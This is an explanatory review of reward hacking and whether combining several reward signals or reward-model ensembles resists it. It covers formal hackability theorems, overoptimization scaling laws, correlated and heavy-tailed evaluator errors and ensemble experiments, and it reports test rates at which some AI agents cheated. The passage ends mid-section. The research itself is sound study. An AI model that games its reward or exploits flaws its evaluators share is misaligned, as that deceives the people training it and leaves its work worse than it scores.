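# Whether Multiple Independent Reward Signals Make Reward Hacking Harder

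## The 2016 proposal and the terms needed to judge it

In reinforcement learning, a program, a model or a person scores an AI system's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the system in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing an action or an answer in each situation, and they call the score the reward signal. Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the designers would not endorse. One proposed remedy is to score the system in several ways at once, in the hope that a trick that works on one scorer will fail on the others.

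Reward hacking arises because designers can rarely score what they care about directly, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups the proxies used for today's language models by whether the judgement comes from people, other AI models, or programs such as unit tests and answer checkers. Human judgement usually enters through a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices to score the preferred kind of answer higher. Programs are more objective but check less. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess, even if the reasoning is made up.

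*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how a proxy fails. The designers want a clean office, but the robot can confirm that only through its camera, so they reward it for seeing no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning or by closing its eyes. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean up. If they reward it for the amount of bleach it uses, because bleach use normally tracks cleaning, it can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

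Reward hacking remains common in some current models and rare in others. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. The hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

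### The "Multiple Rewards" entry

Amodei and colleagues listed ten approaches to preventing reward hacking and called them preliminary. The list includes a cap on the reward, deliberate vulnerabilities that act as trip wires, and a reward function that looks for ways the policy might be fooling it. The seventh entry, "Multiple Rewards", is four sentences long and begins with the claim that a combination of rewards "may be more difficult to hack and more robust".

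The entry describes two kinds of multiple rewards. The rewards could be different physical implementations of the same mathematical function. For the robot, that might mean two cameras with separate electronics, both counting visible mess. This protects against a fault or tampering in one camera, but a robot that sweeps everything under the rug still satisfies both. The rewards could also be different proxies for the same informal goal, such as the camera's count, the weight of dirt in the robot's bin, and a rating from the office staff. These proxies have different flaws, and the hope is that no single trick will satisfy all of them.

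The designers then need an aggregation rule, a formula that merges the signals into one reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested the average, the minimum, quantiles (the median is one), or "something else entirely". The invented scores below, each out of 10, show what such rules do.

| Behaviour | Camera | Dirt in bin | Staff rating | Mean | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the whole office | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7 | 8 |
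| Closes its eyes | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Each night spills dust in the open and sweeps it up, ignoring the corners | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

With the camera alone, the robot's best option is to close its eyes. Any of the three rules corrects that, but they differ in how much one broken signal can affect the combined score. If the camera score had no ceiling and a software bug raised it to 100, the robot with closed eyes would have a mean of 34, while its minimum would stay at 0 and its median at 2. The last row illustrates the warning by Amodei and colleagues, in the entry's final sentence, that some bad behaviours may affect all the reward functions in a correlated manner. Spilling dust beats honest cleaning under every rule. No formula that rises with each score can rank honest cleaning higher, because spilling dust scores at least as high on all three signals.

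The entry contains no experiment and no argument beyond these four sentences. It cites only a chapter on multi-objective optimization, which studies trade-offs between goals. Amodei and colleagues did sketch an experiment for reward hacking in general, but it involved agents that can distort their own perception and did not combine rewards. Their claim about multiple rewards is a conjecture ("may be"), and testing it requires defining more exactly what hacking is and what would make it harder.

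### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, and write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true goal, a policy change that improves the proxy reward can do worse on the true goal.

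Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it omits a third of the true value, but the pair of rewards is still unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being truly worth less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. Small differences in value can matter as much as omissions. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it then scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

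The definition applies directly to the 2016 proposal because an aggregation rule combines several proxies into one number, which is itself a proxy. It is also very strict, because a proxy fails if any harmful change exists, however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no useful proxy can pass once the policy may also choose at random. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The attic-only reward could pass this test if the robot used to clean rooms only now and then, because reliably cleaning one room would be an improvement.

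### Applying pressure and watching for the fall

Whether training finds an exploit depends on how hard it searches. Experiments mostly apply pressure in one of two ways.

Best-of-K sampling draws K answers to a prompt from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, so raising K means searching harder for a high score. Researchers measure how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For best-of-K, the divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K. It grows slowly with K, from about 1.4 for ten answers to 5.9 for a thousand.

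Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and each step builds on the last. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy generates a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and a reward model scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within the group affect training. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. GRPO also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into answers that the reward model was not trained to score.

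Neither method can show by itself whether the answers are improving, because it tracks only the proxy. Detecting a problem requires a held-out evaluator, a judge that is not used in training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the pattern to look for, called overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps improving while quality, as measured by held-out evaluations or people, eventually degrades.

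The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and later fell, both under best-of-K and under reinforcement learning. For best-of-K it followed

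gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a gentler decline. In their reinforcement learning runs, which used an older algorithm than GRPO, the KL penalty acted like stopping early. It kept the policy from travelling as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

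The pattern has persisted in newer models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and cited more authorities. Accuracy on a larger held-out set had by then dropped by 43 percentage points.

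Part of the explanation is that an evaluator becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), a fixed evaluator judged proofs from a policy in training, and the proof checker Lean supplied the correct verdicts for comparison. Over 250 steps, the evaluator's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 81.7%. Its errors also became more dangerous, with the share of bad proofs it accepted rising from 17.8% to 28.9%.

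More data for a single reward model helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. To double the KL divergence over which optimization keeps helping, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Needing so much more data makes a second signal look attractive, if it works.

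### Three meanings of "harder to hack"

"More difficult to hack" can mean that more search is needed before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 sampled answers. If a second signal lowered β to 0.2, the peak would move to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, which is about nine times as much search.

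It can also mean that hacking does less damage at the worst point. A combined reward might achieve this without delaying the point at which quality starts to fall, or it might delay that point and still let quality collapse afterward. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which true reward rose along with the proxy and then dropped suddenly. A developer with a good held-out evaluator can stop at the peak, and so cares mostly about delay. One who cannot tell when the peak has passed should care more about how far quality falls.

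The strongest meaning of "harder" is that no exploit exists, which Skalse and colleagues call unhackability. Experiments can disprove this but cannot prove it. A search through 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, would probably miss an exploit that turns up once in a billion answers.

### Two meanings of "independent"

The case for using several rewards depends on their being independent, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean that different people built the scorers separately, or that the scorers' errors are statistically independent, so that an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another. Only statistical independence makes it rare for all of them to be wrong at once.

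In the 1980s, some safety-critical systems ran several separately written programs and took a majority vote, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been unrelated. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong in the same way. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

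Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 different models. They counted 429 joint failures among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, against an expected 115. Separate construction still gave some protection despite this overlap. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

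This result is probably too encouraging when applied to rewards, though. Ron and colleagues drew their test inputs at random, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including the rare answers that every scorer overrates. The policy can learn to give such answers routinely, even if the shared error appears in only a few hundred of a million random tests.

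## What theory predicts when imperfect measures are combined

How much a group of evaluators helps depends on how much of their error they have in common. Suppose J evaluators score the same answer a, on scales that the designers have adjusted to match. Evaluator j gives it the score

sⱼ(a) = q(a) + c(a) + uⱼ(a),

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the private error of evaluator j. If every evaluator overrates long answers, that tendency belongs to c. If only one of them has a weakness for bullet points, that belongs to its own u. An evaluator may also be too generous to every answer on a given prompt, but this doesn't change which answer wins.

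### Shared and private error

Averaging the scores leaves q and c unchanged and replaces the private errors with their average. Some private errors are positive where others are negative, so they partly cancel.

To see how much this helps, suppose that the errors average zero, that the shared and private parts are unrelated, and that each evaluator's total error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two evaluators. Because c is all that they share, its variance must be ρσ², which leaves (1 − ρ)σ² for each private error. Averaging J unrelated private errors divides their variance by J, so

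variance of the mean error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of evaluators, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). This number equals J when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. If ρ is positive, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many evaluators there are.

Four evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 have an effective number of 4/2.95, or about 1.36, and their combined error is typically only 14% smaller than a single evaluator's. Four evaluators with uncorrelated errors would halve it. At the same correlation of 0.65, eight evaluators raise the effective number to 1.44, and a hundred would raise it to 1.53, just below the ceiling of 1.54. Keeping four evaluators and halving the correlation would raise it to 2.03, so finding evaluators that make different mistakes can help more than adding any number of similar ones.

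### How search magnifies what is left

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, but best-of-K sampling keeps the answer with the highest score, which is often one whose error happens to be in its favour. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the resulting overstatement, meaning the amount by which the chosen answer's combined score exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside any generosity towards the whole prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

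√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v bounds the spread of the combined error. More exactly, large combined errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. The proof first shows that, for any positive number λ, the largest of K such errors averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 log K/v) makes that sum as small as possible and yields the bound.

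The table applies it to normally distributed errors with σ = 1.

| Evaluators | v | Bound for 1,000 answers | Bound for 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Four, correlation 0.65 | 0.74 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Four, unrelated errors | 0.25 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The effective number of evaluators also gives the extra search needed to undo the benefit. The four correlated evaluators have the same bound with about 12,000 answers (1,000^1.36) as one evaluator has with 1,000. Four unrelated evaluators would need a trillion answers (1,000^4) to reach that bound.

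Afrin and Shihab also put an upper bound of 2√(2v log K) on the quality lost by choosing the top-scoring answer instead of the best one. This bound is loose, since the average loss never exceeded 12% of it in their simulations with normal errors and up to 32 answers per prompt.

The guarantee assumes that the answers come from a fixed source on which the errors average zero. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has seen so far, the next answer's error still averages zero and its spread stays within the same limit. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition. Suppose every evaluator gives 3 points too many to answers that cite many sources, and such answers make up 1% of the original model's output. They then add only 0.03 points to the average error. If training raises their share to 90%, the average error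 rises to about 2.7 points, and averaging over more evaluators does not reduce it. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not claim that the bound covers a policy that evolves together with its evaluators.

### The mean and the minimum

A minimum resists a single broken score better than a mean does, as the example of the faulty camera showed, but it protects much less when the evaluators share errors. If each of three evaluators is fooled by 1 answer in 100 and their errors are independent, only 1 answer in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) fools all three. If 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw they share and their other errors are independent, each evaluator can still be fooled by 1 answer in 100, but slightly more than 1 in 1,000 fool all three. Using three evaluators instead of one then makes a successful exploit about 10 times rarer, rather than 10,000 times rarer.

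| Evaluators | Share of answers that fool all of them | Answers needed for an even chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| Three, independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 |
| Three, with a shared flaw | about 1 in 1,000 | about 690 |

Even full independence only makes joint exploits harder to find. If one answer in a million fools every evaluator, a random search through a million answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Reinforcement learning may find one much sooner because it does not have to draw answers blindly. When the reward is the lowest score from any evaluator, an answer that slightly fools the strictest evaluator earns a slightly higher reward, and training can build on that until another evaluator becomes the strictest.

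Taking the minimum score rejects more good answers than a single evaluator would. If three evaluators each wrongly reject 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, the minimum rejects about 14%. The minimum is most useful against rare, large errors. When errors are small and frequent, it is noisier than the mean. For three independent normal errors, each with variance σ², the variance of the minimum is about 0.56σ², compared with 0.33σ² for the mean.

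### Rare, enormous errors

The variance formula assumes that the errors have a finite variance. The standard example of errors that do not is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out so slowly that it has no mean or variance. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging a thousand such evaluators would be no more reliable than using one. In the standard Cauchy distribution, a single error exceeds 100 about once in 314 draws, and so does the average of three. All three errors exceed 100 together only about once in 31 million draws, so taking the minimum score protects much better against large overestimates. But at least one of the three errors falls below −100 about once in 105 draws, and the minimum then gives a very low score to what may be an excellent answer.

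*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a broader class of heavy-tailed errors, whose tails thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two such independent errors is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, so averaging gives little protection.

The KL penalty that usually keeps a policy close to its original model also fails to prevent reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an answer whose proxy reward is a million points too high once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 10 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.0003, because it rarely behaves differently. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed error there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy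 reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies end up no better than the original model.

Keeping only the top-scoring answers can fail too. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the cut-off eventually selects answers that are no better on average than unselected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse outcome when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. Among the top scores, a higher proxy score then goes with a lower true value.

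Results are much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Independence is a demanding condition, because errors that average zero at every level of quality can still depend on quality. In one of their examples of such errors, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and an evaluator scores answers perfectly except those with a quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores go almost entirely to these middling answers when their errors happen to be large and positive, so harder selection cannot push quality above 1.

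In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors were light-tailed or heavy-tailed. The scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 answers written by a chat model, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but found only extremely improbable strings that yielded small gains. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed, and that the decline Gao and colleagues had measured probably came from a dependence between error and quality. If so, averaging helps only to the extent that this dependence differs between evaluators.

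Designers can rule out enormous errors by capping each score before combining them. The cap does harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy fails when someone optimizes it. Combining proxies helps with some of these much more than with others.

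Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Picking the highest score also favours errors that raise the score, just as a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone will pass over better, shorter ones. Combining proxies helps most with this type. If quality and a single evaluator's error are normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects real quality. That share rises to 58% for the four evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.65, and to 80% for four whose errors are uncorrelated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the basketball example, calls this the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for noise. But if every answer's score is equally noisy, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged, while averaging several evaluators' scores can improve it.

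In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, a reward model may correctly prefer three citations to none, but then give top marks to an answer with fifty. A second evaluator helps if it behaves differently in that unfamiliar range. Evaluators trained on the same ordinary answers may all err in the same direction there, because they have no data from that range to correct them. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour can change sharply as the search grows. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classes both types as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid, which favours stopping early as well as improving the proxy.

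Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Several reward models trained on the same preferences can all learn to do this. Adding a fact-checking program that ignores length would reduce the share of the combined reward that comes from padding, although the program might reward a different misleading feature.

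In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Adding evaluators gives the policy more to defeat, especially when the combined reward is the minimum of their scores, but error rates measured on random answers poorly predict what errors the policy can find by searching for them. Gao and colleagues thought the models they trained in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for models capable of them.

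### A weighted sum is one reward

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns whether an exploit exists at all, whereas the calculations so far concern how likely one is or how much damage it does. If a policy π averages V₁(π) under one signal and V₂(π) under another, it averages w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) under their weighted sum. The weighted sum is itself a reward function, so every theorem about a single proxy also applies to it. Taking the minimum or product of the scores for each action also produces a single reward function.

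Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

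This happens because a policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward favours a fixed direction of change in those frequencies. If two rewards favour different directions and every small change is available, some small change raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because they still leave room for small changes in every direction.

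In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that omitted the kitchen was unhackable when every room was truly worth 1 and the robot either cleaned a room or did not. It becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and is truly worth 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns 0 on the proxy and is truly worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

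A combination of signals can still pass the test if it reproduces the true goal. Three signals that each reward cleaning a different room are all hackable separately, but their equally weighted sum matches the true values exactly. But the weights have to be exactly right. If the kitchen's weight drops to 0.9 while the attic's stays at 1, cleaning only the attic 95% of the time scores higher (0.95) than cleaning only the kitchen every time (0.9), even though its true value is lower.

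Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to combined rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They define hacking as a case where every policy that maximizes the combined reward has less true reward than some other policy. They treat hacking as a property of the combination that can appear even when each signal is legitimate.

One reply is to restrict the policies to a finite set, such as all those that never choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result offers limited reassurance because it shows that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designers' own proxy is one. The proof finds such a proxy by gradually changing one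 reward until two policies that it ranked differently become tied. Language models also choose their words by adjustable probabilities, so they are closer to the case that the main theorem covers.

Another reply is that the definition is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. In their example, a dishwashing proxy might give too little reward for solving climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, and recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

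Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimizing a correlated proxy can improve the true reward if training also penalizes changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength of the penalty as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the original policy. In the error model above, if quality and error are uncorrelated, this strength equals the standard deviation of the combined error. With σ = 1, it is 1 for a single evaluator and 0.86 for four whose errors have a correlation of 0.65. Adding more evaluators at that correlation can't reduce it below 0.81. Adding evaluators therefore lets the policy move somewhat further from its starting point while the guarantee still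 holds.

### What all the proxies leave out

Combined proxies can fail even when each measures its target perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that counts only some of the attributes people value. People's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. Optimization drives the uncounted attributes down because lowering them frees resources for the counted ones. If optimization converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum.

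They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. No amount can fall below zero, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16 (these starting values are invented). If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. Adding diversity to the proxy raises the total to 17.3, but well-being still falls to zero.

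That improvement depends on how far the last attribute can fall. If well-being could drop to −10, and each drop allowed a little more of something else, the total would end near 7 despite the third proxy. The general theorem has two main conditions. First, the feasible states that reach any given level of utility must form a bounded region (formally, a compact set), so that pushing too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for this. Second, some uncounted attribute must have a minimum that is low enough for the level of utility in question. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below that level.

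The argument depends on whether the signals together cover everything that people value. It does not involve noise, so making the evaluators more accurate or more independent does not affect it. The theorem assumes a proxy that rises with each counted attribute, as a mean does. A minimum does not quite meet this assumption, since raising one attribute may leave it unchanged, but the same reasoning works if the system spreads the freed resources over all the counted attributes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a limited set of measures must under-invest in the dimensions of quality that those measures omit.

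Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the system can hold every uncounted attribute constant, true utility rises exactly as much as a suitable proxy does. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the uncounted attributes. People can also change the proxy as training goes on. If the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, people can guarantee progress by always counting the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This works until the most important uncounted attribute matters as much as the counted ones.

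Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, people include in the measure only the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the system holds the others constant. Under further assumptions about the shape of utility and of the resource limits, this process converges on the best possible state. The measure then needs only two attributes at a time, but the pair has to change along the way.

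### The case for multi-objective methods

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, propose making the plurality of human goals explicit by giving an agent a broad set of objectives, such as preference fulfilment, happiness, autonomy and fairness. Each would serve as a safety objective for the others. For example, an agent that pursued happiness by confining people to a pleasant "gilded cage" would do badly on autonomy.

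Some researchers favour rules under which a loss on one objective counts for more than an equal gain on another. Suppose that a score of x contributes −e^(−x) to the total. Scores of 5 and 5 then give a total of about −0.01, while scores of 12 and 0 give about −1.00, even though their plain sum is higher (12 against 10). Because the lowest score largely determines the total, the rule resists exploits that raise one score at another's expense. It does not resist tricks like the robot's dust-spilling, which raise every score.

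A commenter on their essay objected that any function of several objectives is itself a single, more complicated objective. Smith replied that their method keeps separate estimates of how well each action serves each objective, and combines them only when choosing an action. Another reply pointed to lexicographic ordering, which compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties, so it never produces a single number. But when policies can vary continuously, exact ties are rare, so the top objective settles nearly every comparison and its flaws carry over to the policy chosen.

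Smith and colleagues acknowledge that designers also have to put the objectives on comparable scales so that none dominates by accident. They add that more objectives can interact in more ways, which may make the agent harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives may have an incentive to alter or remove some of them.

According to the commenter, people can inspect separate scores and change how the agent combines them while it is running, which a single number does not allow. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for a method that keeps the reward as several separate dimensions during training. It does not claim to eliminate hacking, since the underlying preference model can be wrong about matters outside its training. But a person or program can watch for the imbalance that appears when a policy gains on one dimension while neglecting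 the rest. This check would miss an exploit that raises all the dimensions together.

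## Experiments with several reward models trained for the same goal

The easiest way to get several reward signals is to train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned to predict text through pretraining. Developers then modify it to output a score and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on comparisons between answers. The members of an ensemble often differ only in their random seed, a number that determines chance choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Whether the ensemble helps depends on whether different seeds lead to different mistakes.

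### A test with synthetic preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. Following Gao and colleagues, it used a gold reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The reward models trained on these labels were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in most experiments. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels. The five reward models in each ensemble shared a pretrained model and a dataset and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

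The experiments compared the mean and the minimum of the five scores with an uncertainty-penalized rule, which subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when that multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Uncertainty-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
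| Bad answer that fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under the mean, the answer that one reward model overrates ranks above the good answer. The two more cautious rules avoid this error, but all three rules give the top rank to the answer that every model overrates.

Best-of-K sampling drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell eventually when the ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, but not when it used the minimum or the uncertainty-penalized rule.

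These percentages overstate the effect, because a reward score has no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts. Head-to-head comparisons are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, an ensemble's chosen answer beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. For reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, this rose to 72% when the ensemble used the mean and 74% when it used the uncertainty-penalized rule.

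Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the uncertainty-penalized rule reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

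They also measured how far the five members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that only some members overrated. The variance grew only about 20% under the uncertainty-penalized rule. Ensembles of four and five performed similarly in most cases, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The variance formula predicts such diminishing returns when evaluators' errors are correlated.

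### Twenty-five reward models per task

The members of those ensembles all inherited whatever their common pretrained model had learned. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They combined these into fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members share a pretrained model, and pretraining ensembles, whose five members each come from a different one.

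The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding unsupported claims. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks and from a dataset about whether one text supports another for the third.

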